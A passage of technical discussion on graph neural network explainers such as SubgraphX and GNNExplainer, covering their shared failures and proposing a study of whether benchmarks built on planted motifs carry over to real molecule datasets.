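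Some failures carry over for similar reasons. SubgraphX can't mark two distant toxic groups without also including the atoms between them, and GNNExplainer can't show that an atom at the end of a chain counts against "more than four rings". Both limits also appear on planted houses and cycles, where finding them takes little effort.

The existing studies don't show how well the average scores carry over to real graphs. A better study would use the same explainers, architectures and measure on planted motifs with constant features, planted motifs with informative features, and molecules with balanced groups. It would classify whole graphs in all three cases and test what each network relies on. If the ranking of explainers changed between the two planted versions but was the same on the molecules as on the motifs with informative features, the missing features would explain the change, and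 planted motifs with informative features would be a reasonable substitute for molecules.
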